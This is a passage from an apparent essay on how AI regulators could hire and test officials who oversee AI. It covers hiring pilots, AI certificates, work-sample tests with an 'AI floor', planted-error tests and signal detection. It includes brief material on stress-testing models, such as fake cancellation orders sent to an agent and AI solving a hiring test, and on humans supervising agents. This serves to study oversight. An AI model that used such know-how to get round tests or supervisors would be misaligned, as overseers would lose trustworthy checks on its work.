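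I still think the pilots are decent evidence that specialists' interviews give managers usable lists of candidates, but they were expensive. USDS's *Round One Pilots* puts the work at 57.5 hours for each of eight specialists and 115 hours for each of two HR officers, or 690 hours per round. With five hires, the cost was $6,692 each. USDS says six hires would bring this down to the industry average, but its own figures imply it would take eight. An AI authority that made only two hires from a similar round would spend about $16,700 on each.

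An authority hiring its first AI reviewers has no specialists to interview candidates. It could borrow some from a university or another regulator. USDS recommends that agencies with few vacancies or few specialists recruit together and share the resulting list of candidates, which could suit small EU member states that all need the same kind of official.

### What the government did next

The method spread slowly. According to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, nine-tenths of job announcements open to the public around early 2021 still relied only on self-assessment and the HR résumé check. These announcements led to a job offer 55% of the time, so Interior's earlier round with no selections was worse than usual. The rate was similar (53%) for announcements that added another type of assessment. Every announcement that used specialists led to an offer, but there were very few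 such announcements, and agencies may have saved the method for jobs they were determined to fill.

In December 2024 the Chance to Compete Act directed agencies to use objective assessments as far as possible. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, says in a paper on the Act that the State Department and others have since used the specialists' method, but that it takes too much staff time for jobs with very many applicants. The government receives more than 22 million applications a year for at most 300,000 jobs. Written tests are cheaper to run but expensive to create. According to anecdotal reports, a test for a new occupation can take 18 months and cost $250,000 to develop and validate.

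The same paper describes how applicants game the questionnaires. Those who know the unwritten rules copy keywords from the job announcement into their résumés and rate themselves "expert" at everything. Skilled applicants who rate themselves modestly may never reach a manager.

Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reports that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has begun to check whether its more than 600 job categories reflect the skills that the work now requires. A better list of skills will help agencies write tests, but agencies will still have to find out which applicants have those skills.

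### What recruiters reward

Private employers respond to claims of AI skill even when nothing backs them up. Stephany and colleagues recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and showed them pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer. Participants chose which candidate in each pair to invite to an interview, making 22,195 choices in total. Some CVs didn't mention AI, some listed AI skills without proof, and some included a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a technology company or a university.

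Listing AI skills on a CV raised the chance of an interview invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points, but backing them with a certificate added little. Among applicants with no disadvantage of age or education, a CV with a company certificate had a 62% chance of being chosen over a similar CV without AI skills, only slightly higher than for a CV that listed the skills without a certificate.

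The researchers describe one exception, office assistants without a degree, for whom a university certificate worked best. But the certificate multiplied their odds of an invitation by about 2.8 and a bare claim by about 2.5, a gap well within the margin of error. In all six groups of older or less educated applicants, a bare claim had a larger estimated benefit than a LinkedIn Learning certificate. This may be because the CVs with bare claims also described AI work in the applicant's previous jobs, so recruiters were comparing a certificate with apparent experience.

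The experiment measured recruiters' beliefs about applicants who list AI skills. It can't show whether such people have those skills, because the applicants were fictional. Given the same CVs, recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose the software engineer who listed AI skills up to about 75% of the time, while for those who rarely used it the figure was often close to 50%. If an authority leaves the first screening of applications to someone who uses AI often, it will probably interview more people who mention AI, whether or not they can review an audit.

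Choosing between two CVs is also a simpler decision than filling a job. The participants could not reject both applicants, and when two applicants are otherwise alike, one extra line can decide the choice. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to real British vacancies, some with advanced AI qualifications and some without. The qualifications had no significant effect on callbacks overall, though they seemed to help in engineering and marketing. The applications date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so both studies may be right for their own time. I trust the direction of the later, CV-choice result more than its size.

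### When cover letters stopped carrying information

A good cover letter used to be a signal in Spence's sense, because it took effort that the best applicants were more willing to make. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with each bid for a small job. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job, and proposals copied from the same worker's other applications lost most of their points.

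Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By spring 2024 the figure had fallen to $14.85. Employers had good reason to care less:

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the applicant of a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point on the proposal | +1.7 points | about 0 |
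| Average score of proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Proposals' scores became more spread out, but the differences no longer predicted who would do the job well. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9, and among these, the ones that took longer to write scored lower.

The time a worker spent reading the job description and writing the proposal still predicted a five-star result almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see that time. This suggests that an AI authority may still learn about applicants by watching how they work on a task, even after the finished text is no longer informative.

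Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if proposals disappeared as a signal altogether. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are predictions from a model fitted to the market before ChatGPT, and real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The real data are also limited because job ratings exist only for workers who were hired.

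Most of these proposals took under two minutes to write, so even a mediocre AI could make them useless as evidence about the applicants. A ten-page sample audit report used to take days, but AI agents can now write one too. An authority that asks applicants to write such a report at home therefore learns little about whether they did the thinking themselves.

### Certifying a skill that someone has tested

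Certificates can matter much more if they report the results of a real test. In *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills* (Carranza, Garlick and colleagues, 2022), 6,891 young people looking for work in Johannesburg took six tests, including numeracy, communication and planning. Most had little work experience, and local employers didn't trust school grades much.

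The researchers randomly assigned testing days to different treatments. On some days, people received 20 colour copies of a certificate showing their name, identity number, results and the logos of the World Bank and Harambee, a well-known employment organisation that ran the tests. On other days, people received the same results on a single plain sheet without a name or logo. A control group was not told its results. Three to four months later, the researchers reached 96% of participants by phone.

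| | Control | Plain sheet | Branded certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 30.9% | +1.1 points (could be chance) | +5.2 points |
| Weekly earnings | – | +16% | +34% |
| Correct beliefs about own results | 39% | +12 points | +16 points |

Both treatments taught people nearly the same amount about their own skills, so the extra jobs seem to have come mainly from employers believing the branded certificate. But people with the plain sheet also had fewer copies and no encouragement to share them, which may explain part of the difference.

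In a separate experiment, the researchers sent real applicants' résumés to employers. An application with a certificate was 11% more likely to lead to an interview when no other application for the job included one. This advantage vanished as more of the applications included certificates. Part of a certificate's value to its holder may therefore come from its rarity, so early holders of a new AI certificate could do well even if employers learn little from it.

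The Johannesburg certificates also showed whether each person was in the top, middle or bottom third on each test. Scores on different tests were only loosely related, and the researchers found signs that the certificates worked by helping employers match people to suitable jobs, more than by identifying a few who were better at everything. An AI authority could use that kind of detail, because it might need one person who can rerun a statistical analysis and another who knows discrimination law, and it couldn't tell them apart from a simple "pass".

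Like the federal pilots, this study didn't measure how well people did their jobs. Hourly wages rose 20%, which hints that employers were satisfied. But the tests covered general skills for entry-level work, so the results can't be applied directly to a lawyer or engineer with ten years of experience, whom employers already know a good deal about.

### What AI certificates test

The best-known certificate in AI governance is probably the AIGP (Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Its exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, which laws and standards apply to it, and how organisations should govern its development and use. Candidates need no experience.

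ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) in 2025. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques. Candidates must already hold ISACA's general certificate for IT auditors or a comparable qualification. An employer who sees "AAIA" on a CV therefore learns that the applicant is a qualified auditor, which could be more useful to know than that the applicant passed the AI exam.

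Both exams seem useful for checking that someone knows the basic terms and rules, but neither requires candidates to examine an AI system or a real audit file. A question might describe an audit that left out 1,500 applicants who never stated their sex, and ask which of four problems this creates. In a real review, the official has to notice that the applicants are missing and identify the problem without a list of options.

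In January 2026, LinkedIn began to display skill levels that software companies award to their own users. The first partners included Replit and Lovable, whose products build software from written instructions, and Descript, an audio and video editor. The companies assess how people use the product and what they make with it, and a user's level can rise with continued use.

These levels are harder to fake than an entry in the skills section, because a person has to use the tool to earn them. But they measure skill at using AI rather than overseeing it. A user who accepts every suggestion might produce more and advance faster than one who stops to check. The software companies also have a reason to award levels generously, because each one displayed advertises their product.

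### Whether AI could earn them

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam, and models have improved greatly since. I expect any leading model of late 2026 to pass both the AIGP and AAIA exams.

The certificates are still worth something, because candidates sit both exams under supervision, at a test centre or on camera. As long as the supervision works, a pass shows that the person knew the answers. But that knowledge is worth less to an employer when any official can ask a chatbot which article of the AI Act applies. Knowing when to ask, and when the chatbot is wrong, is now more valuable, and a multiple-choice exam barely tests either.

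AI can more easily inflate LinkedIn's levels. The user and the AI produce the work together, so a high level could reflect the user's good judgement or a good model. An AI agent could presumably also run someone's account for weeks and build up an impressive record. Exams taken at home have the same weakness, and a test that allows AI needs tasks that candidates can't pass just by submitting the AI's answer.

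### Whether holders are better at oversight

No published study seems to have tested whether holders of the AIGP, the AAIA or LinkedIn's levels are better than other people at finding faults in AI systems. Salary surveys wouldn't show this, since recruiters may reward a certificate simply because they believe in it, as Stephany and colleagues found with unsupported claims of skill.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. In 2008 the economists Kane, Rockoff and Staiger compared certified and uncertified teachers in New York City and found that their pupils' progress differed little on average, but varied greatly among teachers with the same certification status. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that hospital patients were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission if their newly qualified doctor had scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter on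 the certification exam for internal medicine. Supervisors' ratings of the doctors during training showed no such link.

The medical exam consists largely of detailed patient cases, which may help explain its success. The researchers also used doctors' scores, which are more informative than a pass or fail result. An employer who sees only "AIGP" on a CV can't tell whether the candidate barely passed or got nearly everything right.

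The organisations that run the AI exams could find out fairly cheaply whether theirs work as well. They could ask 200 recent candidates to review the same set of AI audits, some with known faults, and compare the results with their exam scores. A sample of 200 is enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero. It should include candidates who failed, because a study of certificate holders alone would leave out most of the weak scorers and could miss a real correlation between exam scores and performance.

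## Work-sample tests in which AI may be used

A work-sample test gives candidates a piece of the real job, such as a bias audit to review. These tests are among the better predictors of job performance, though estimates of how much better vary. Many supervisors now have an AI assistant at work, so a realistic test would include one, but the assistant may be able to complete the whole test without the candidate's help.

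Bans on using AI in tests are hard to enforce. City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training* reports that an audit partner and registered company auditor at KPMG Australia had to pay $10,000 and resit a test about AI after uploading the course manual to an AI tool to answer a question. Cyber Daily's *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) counts 28 such cases at the firm since July. Even if a ban were perfectly enforced, the test couldn't show whether an official catches an AI assistant's mistakes or passes them on, which is part of the skill.

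### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues worked out what happens to a test when candidates can send in the AI's own answer. They start from item response theory, which relates a person's ability to their chance of passing an item (one task or question):

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If a is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and someone one unit below passes 27% of the time.

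Now suppose that everyone who can do the human part of the task passes, and everyone else submits the AI's answer, which passes with probability c. The chance of passing becomes F + (1 − F)c, which is the same as:

P = c + (1 − c)F

Peh and colleagues call c the AI floor. The formula is the standard one for guessing on multiple-choice exams. Blind guessing among four options succeeds about a quarter of the time, but an AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

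If 100 candidates have an ability equal to the item's difficulty and the floor is 0.5, 50 can do the work and 25 of the other 50 pass by copying the AI. A third of the 75 passes therefore reflect the AI's skill.

The floor weakens the test by more than that. Statisticians use an item's "information" to measure how well it separates people of similar ability, and the share left after a floor is 1 − c/P. In this example, that is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or a third, so three such items are needed to match one without a floor.

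| AI floor | Information left at the item's difficulty | Items needed to replace 10 without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | about 11 |
| 0.10 | 82% | about 12 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 15 |
| 0.30 | 54% | about 19 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 30 |

An item loses more information when few candidates can do the work. If only 10% can, a floor of 0.5 gives a pass rate of 55% and leaves 9% of the information. An authority that mainly wants to identify officials who can't review an audit would learn very little from this item.

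### Measuring the floor before anyone sits the test

Testers can estimate the floor by giving the task to the AI many times and marking its answers, but they have to try every approach that takes little effort and none of the skill being tested. A candidate might paste in the whole task, paste it in pieces, pass on each new message as it arrives, or tidy up the AI's reply mechanically. The floor is the success rate of the approach that works best. If pasting the whole task passes 10% of the time and pasting it in pieces passes 60%, the floor is 60%.

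In ten of the 16 items that Peh and colleagues designed, the work itself kept out a "plain copier", who pastes the task into an AI system and submits the reply. Only three of those ten held up against stronger strategies in every condition, and three more held up only if the candidate pasted once.

A few failed attempts by the AI don't prove that the floor is low. If its answer passed 45% of the time, it would still fail five times in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five straight failures show, with 95% confidence, only that the floor is below about 0.45. Lowering that bound to 0.10 takes 29 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.05 takes 59. Testing four strategies raises the chance that one of them looks safe by luck. With the correction that Peh and colleagues recommend, a bound of 0.10 would take 42 straight failures for each strategy, or 168 in total, but their own routine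 check uses only five runs.

Testers also have to repeat the runs whenever the model changes. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test for engineers at Anthropic that more than 1,000 applicants have completed since early 2024, with AI allowed. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by leaving the work to Claude. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume rebuilt the test around the parts where Opus 4 struggled and cut the time to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human result within that limit.

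Hume's third version consists of strange programming puzzles that Opus 4.5 failed. Early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but the puzzles look much less like the job. An AI authority might be able to write equally strange puzzles, but it would have to show that skill at solving them is related to skill at reviewing audits.

Small changes to an item's wording can also change how the AI performs. In one of Peh and colleagues' items, the AI usually left in a fault that a careful person would remove. Adding six facts to the materials reduced the rate of that fault from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10 when the whole task was pasted in, although the facts made no difference to the human task. So an authority that makes a fresh version of an item by changing the employer's name and sector needs to measure the item's floor again.

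### Difficulties that the AI overcame

In late October 2026, Peh and colleagues made about 700 runs with one current commercial model while designing their test. Many familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect on it:

- It used facts from a side panel or behind a button once someone had pasted them in.
- It got a multi-step calculation right in 5 of 5 runs.
- It noticed two conflicting figures in 10 of 10.
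- It followed a rule buried in the materials in 10 of 10.
- Given a faulty draft and its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs on two tasks.
- As an agent dealing with customer messages overnight, it acted safely even with a one-line instruction. It made no refunds and ignored fake orders to cancel purchases.

Someone writing an audit-review test would naturally choose most of these. A file whose summary and data disagree might be a fair challenge for an official working alone, but an AI assistant would probably spot the conflict before the official did.

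The final grading rules were much better at stopping copiers from passing. Of 155 plain-copier runs on 12 items, one reached the passing standard, 85 were acceptable at a basic level and 69 fell below that. This result is encouraging but optimistic, because the team had revised the items against the same model until they worked. If the runs were spread evenly, each item had about 13, and even 13 runs without a pass would only bound a plain copier's pass rate on that item below about 0.21. The 155 runs also didn't include the stronger strategies.

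### What the candidate still has to do

One of the three main remedies Peh and colleagues propose is to lock the finished work, switch off the AI and ask candidates about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it describes the work correctly, even if the work is wrong, so the test can separate people who made a mistake from people who don't know what they submitted. Programming teachers have tried something similar. In a 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues, about a third of students had trouble explaining programs they had written themselves, and many of those programs worked correctly in testing.

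A second remedy is to release some of the information partway through the task. A candidate who pasted everything into a model at the start and submitted the reply can't have used a message that arrived 20 minutes later, however capable the model. But this doesn't stop a candidate who pastes in the new message too.

The third is to include a decision that belongs to someone else. An official might be asked to confirm that a hiring tool is lawful when only the legal department can do so. Models tend to offer a recommendation anyway, and the candidate has to notice the overreach. In one task, the model mostly handed the decision back until the designers removed two sentences that pointed to the issue. It then recommended a course of action in 7 or 8 of 10 runs.

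The mathematics follows from the assumptions, but the practical claims need more caution because all five authors work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test as a commercial product. They used simulated candidates, and the team's own AI assistant marked the 700 runs. No study has yet shown that the scores separate real people who use AI well from those who don't.

The test also deliberately avoids measuring knowledge of the job by putting every necessary fact in the materials. That is sensible for comparing people from different professions. But an AI supervisor's oversight expertise includes knowledge of statistics and discrimination law, so an authority couldn't use the test as its only measure.

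### Being good alone and being good with AI

An authority could avoid these problems by testing everyone without AI if the people who work best alone also worked best with it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which measured that ability more precisely.

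If ability without AI and ability with AI both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half without AI has a 61% chance of being in the top half with it when the correlation between the two is 0.34, and a 72% chance when it is 0.64. A test without AI is therefore useful, but it would put quite a lot of people in the wrong half. The gap may be a different size in oversight work. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right by itself, and a current model would get more right, leaving less room for people to differ.

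The kind of help also mattered. People who could converse with the AI improved even on questions that it couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. An official who receives only a risk score can't reply either, so a test should allow the same kind of exchange with the AI as the job does.

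*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to office work. The researchers paired 93 American freelancers with AI agents for 386 sessions on tasks from their own occupations, and treated each score as the sum of the person's skill, the agent's skill and chance. Because people worked with several agents, the researchers could estimate each part separately. When working with an agent, the top quarter of workers beat the same agent working alone 74% of the time, and the bottom quarter did so 27% of the time.

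The bottom quarter's result casts doubt on the idea that the agent's own work sets a minimum level of performance. These people could have submitted that work unchanged, but many apparently made it worse. An official who does this to good AI work is a bigger concern for an authority than one who copies it.

The gap between 74% and 27% is probably overstated, because the researchers ranked people partly on the same sessions in which they counted wins. Anyone who was lucky in their four or so sessions was more likely to land in the top quarter. A fairer check would rank workers on half of their sessions and count wins in the other half. Anyone can now try this, because the project's page, Collaborative Gym's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration*, announced the release of the data in August 2026. Shao and colleagues warn against using the scores to screen individual workers.

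Neither study tested whether people can supervise an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising one and found that their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. Participants ran many checks but left out the one that would have revealed a hidden fault. A marker who gave credit for the number of checks would have rated them too highly.

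No validated test seems to cover the whole job of controlling an agent. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed 24 publications and found no individual test that covered all of these skills:

- giving an agent only the permissions it needs
- noticing when new evidence has made the plan wrong
- keeping a working version to return to, and knowing when to restart or ask for help
- keeping the agent's work separate from the review of it, and parallel agents separate from each other
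- checking that the work was done instead of trusting the agent's report, and recording which checks failed or never ran

Some existing tests cover parts of the list. Verí searched selectively and was the only person to classify the tests, so a suitable one may exist elsewhere. The list is a proposal, and nobody has shown that the skills on it are correlated.

### Why one task is not enough

Someone who reviews a hiring audit well may review a chatbot audit badly. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed practical tests in school science and mathematics, and in jobs in the US Navy and Marine Corps. In one of the studies, pupils had to find the most absorbent paper towel, work out what was inside six electrical boxes and test which surroundings bugs preferred. Trained markers agreed well with each other, but people's results varied so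 much between tasks that a reliable score required many tasks.

Some of the variation in scores may come from the day of the test rather than the task. The later *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* acknowledges that people usually do each task only once, so researchers can't tell whether a low score reflects a difficult task or a bad day. An authority could reduce the effect of both by spreading several tasks over two days.

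Suppose the correlation between officials' scores on any two audit reviews is 0.2 (an invented figure). The standard formula for the reliability of k equally good tasks is:

reliability = 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

Ten tasks give a reliability of 0.71, and reaching 0.80 takes 16. An AI floor of 0.2 on every task would raise the number needed for 0.80 to about 25. At 90 minutes each, even 16 tasks would take 24 hours. Shorter tasks would reduce the testing time, but Hume chose a long task partly because long problems are harder for AI to finish alone.

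An authority that only wants to know how good its unit is overall can set fewer tasks per official than one that wants to assess individuals. Thirty officials could each do two tasks drawn from a larger set, which would give 60 results for the average. Two tasks per person would be too few to decide whom to promote.

### Setting the pass mark

Testers often use a panel of experts to decide what score is good enough. In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates that person's chance of passing each item. The pass mark is the sum of a judge's estimates, averaged across judges. For a short test of audit review, it might look like this:

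| What the official must do | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the missing applicants | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Distrust a ratio based on 20 people | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Ask how recruiters use the ranking | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave the legal decision to the lawyers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The pass mark is 2.5 out of 4, so a candidate needs three passes. In a common variation, judges see each other's estimates and then revise them. This makes them agree more, but *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion did not bring the estimates closer to candidates' real results. *Standard setting* collects recommended panel sizes, which range from 5 to 30 judges.

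Judges may also picture quite different people as "only just competent". *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* points out that specialists may not know what a candidate at that level should be able to do. This would be a serious problem in AI oversight, where hardly anyone has seen enough officials at work to know what that level looks like.

If candidates can use AI, the judges also need to know each item's floor, the chance that an answer copied from the AI is correct. Suppose a test has 20 items and a pass mark of 12. A candidate who copies every answer from the AI has about a 0.5% chance of passing if every item has a floor of 0.3, and a 25% chance if every item has a floor of 0.5.

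### An item for an AI regulator

The earlier hiring audit, with a ratio of 0.80 and 1,500 applicants who never stated their sex, could become a test item. In the simplest version, candidates would receive the file and an AI assistant, then write a memo on whether the audit is sound. This would probably fail as a test, because the assistant is likely to notice the missing applicants and redo the calculation.

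A better version might take 100 minutes:

1. For 50 minutes, the candidate studies the file with the assistant and drafts a memo to the head of unit.
2. For 10 minutes, without the assistant, the candidate phones an actor playing the employer's compliance manager. Medical schools use actors as patients in the same way, so that every student meets the same case. Asked how recruiters use the ranking, the manager says that they "use all of it". If the candidate presses for evidence, the manager reads from a log showing that recruiters opened the CVs of only 120 of the 1,000 men and 72 of the 1,000 women. The manager ends by asking the candidate to confirm that the tool is lawful.
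3. For 25 minutes, the candidate finishes the memo with the assistant.
4. For 15 minutes, with the memo locked and the assistant off, the candidate answers questions about it. One might ask which conclusion would change if the log covered only a single month.

The log doesn't support the audit, because recruiters opened 12% of the men's CVs and 7.2% of the women's, a ratio of 0.60. To pass, a candidate has to obtain and use the log, explain what the missing applicants mean for the result, leave the legal decision to the legal department, and answer correctly about the memo. Some candidates should get a log that supports the audit, so that candidates can't pass by always reporting a problem.

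The most obvious low-effort strategy is to have the assistant write a list of questions, which might well include a request for the log, and read them out on the phone. Testers can simulate this by having a second model play the manager from the same script. They can also test the three simpler ways of pasting in the file. If each of the four strategies failed all 42 runs, they could put the floor below 0.10. If reading out the list often got the log, they would have to rewrite the manager's answers and start again. They would also need several experienced reviewers to pass the item, to show that it is possible.

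The item meets several of the requirements: candidates can use the assistant for the parts of the job where an official would have it, new information arrives halfway through, and the final questions test whether candidates understand their own memo. But the phone call may favour confident talkers, and the item covers none of Verí's skills for controlling agents. A reliable score for one person might also require 16 or more tasks, of which this is only one, and all 168 runs would have to be repeated whenever the model changes.

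If the AI still passes every version of the item, this part of the review no longer needs a skilled official, and the authority should test officials on the work that remains. If the AI fails, the authority still has to check whether officials who review real audits well pass the item more often than those who don't.

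## Tests with planted errors

In a planted-error test, testers put known faults into otherwise sound material and record what a reviewer flags. Because they know where the faults are, they can count how many the reviewer missed, which a manager usually can't do by reading the reviewer's ordinary work.

For the hiring audit, testers might start with 120 audit files that several specialists have checked, and plant errors in 20 of them. In one file they could delete the line saying that the data came from other employers. In another they could base a reassuring ratio on only 20 applicants. The official reads all 120 files and marks each one as sound or flawed.

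The test needs the 100 error-free files because, as Peh and colleagues point out, a test that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. In one part of their own test, candidates check an AI-written draft, and a program inserts the errors after the AI has replied. The team had first told the AI to state a falsehood itself, but it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed to candidates that an error was meant to be planted.

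A "sound" file may also contain a real mistake that the specialists overlooked, so testers should check each apparent false alarm before counting it against the reviewer.

### Comparing two reviewers

Suppose two officials take this test:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed files flagged | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Sound files flagged | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.17 |

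A catches more faults but also flags six times as many sound files. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It assumes that every file arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed files arouse more on average, but the levels of suspicion for flawed and sound files overlap, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The reviewer flags any file that arouses suspicion above a threshold, called the criterion.

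Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282. A scores 1.282 − (−0.524) = 1.81, and B scores 0.524 − (−1.645) = 2.17. B is better at telling flawed files from sound ones, and A catches more only because A has a lower threshold for flagging a file. If B lowered the threshold enough to flag 30 of the 100 sound files, as A did, the theory predicts that B would catch 19 of the 20 flawed ones.

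B's lead could easily be luck, though, because there were so few flawed files. The difference in d′ is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.54. Testers would need roughly nine times as many files of both kinds for a gap of this size to be convincing. That is too many for one sitting, but an authority could collect results over several years or pool those of a whole unit.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

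The reviewer with the higher d′ isn't always the better choice. Suppose A and B each review 1,000 real audits, of which 50 are flawed, and perform as they did on the test. A misses 5 flawed audits and wrongly flags 285 sound ones, while B misses 15 and wrongly flags about 48. A therefore catches 10 more flawed audits than B, with about 24 extra false alarms for each.

The authority should prefer A if missing a flawed audit costs it more than 24 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes a day of work worth €500, A is better when missing a flawed audit costs more than about €12,000. If half the audits were flawed, A would be better if a miss cost more than 1.25 times as much as a false alarm.

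The authority could also ask either of them to change their threshold. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best one. If only mistakes carry a cost, it reduces to flagging a file when

likelihood ratio > (sound files ÷ flawed files) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the file were flawed than if it were sound. If 5% of files are flawed and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1, so the official should flag any file that looks more like a flawed one than a sound one. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the right-hand side falls to 0.19, and the official should flag a file even when the evidence is up to five times more likely for a sound file than for a flawed one. If an authority doesn't tell its officials how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, each of them has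 to guess.

### When faults are rare

One in six of the 120 test files is flawed, but the share in a real caseload could be far lower, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

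*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity didn't change reliably. They could still tell targets from other things, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. For example, if B became cautious enough to flag only 1% of sound files, B's hit rate would fall from 70% to 44% with no loss of skill.

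Professional baggage screeners and radiologists shifted about as much as novices did. The professionals may well find more targets overall, but their experience doesn't seem to protect them from this effect. The average of 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Most of this research involves looking for objects in pictures, so it is less clear what happens when someone reads audits. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and officials seldom get that feedback. In some experiments without it, people sorting items into categories shifted the other way and began to count milder cases as the rare type. An official who hardly ever sees a seriously flawed audit might therefore start objecting to trivial defects.

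A test with many flawed files could therefore overstate or understate the hit rate at work. Making faults as rare in the test as they are at work requires many more files, because at a rate of 1% it takes 2,000 files to include 20 faults. Some employers solve this by planting faults in real work.

### Planted threats at airports

Many airports use threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records the share of these images that screeners detect and gives them feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum share must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

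*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of planted threats, and cites rates of about 80% and 90% from earlier studies. But the screeners may have recognised some of the planted images as fake. When 51 of the airport's screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% contained a visible artefact, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for images with a bag. In earlier interviews, screeners had mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one.

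The score is also only a hit rate, so a screener who stopped every bag would get 100%, although people would soon notice the long queue.

Covert tests produce much worse results. In the United States, investigators from the Department of Homeland Security pose as passengers and try to carry mock bombs or weapons through checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that the investigators succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials briefed on the results. In one attempt, the investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. For *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether the failure rate in a later round was 80%, and the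 source said they were "in the ballpark".

The 88% detection rate for projected images and the 4% rate in covert tests aren't directly comparable. They come from different countries, and projected images test only how well someone reads an X-ray, whereas a covert test also involves metal detectors, searches and procedures. The investigators who carry out covert tests also know those procedures in detail. A former head of the TSA called them "super terrorists", able to hide things in ways that real terrorists couldn't. The 4% is therefore a better guide to how often screeners would catch an expert attacker than to how often they would catch an average passenger with a knife.

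### Announced and blind tests

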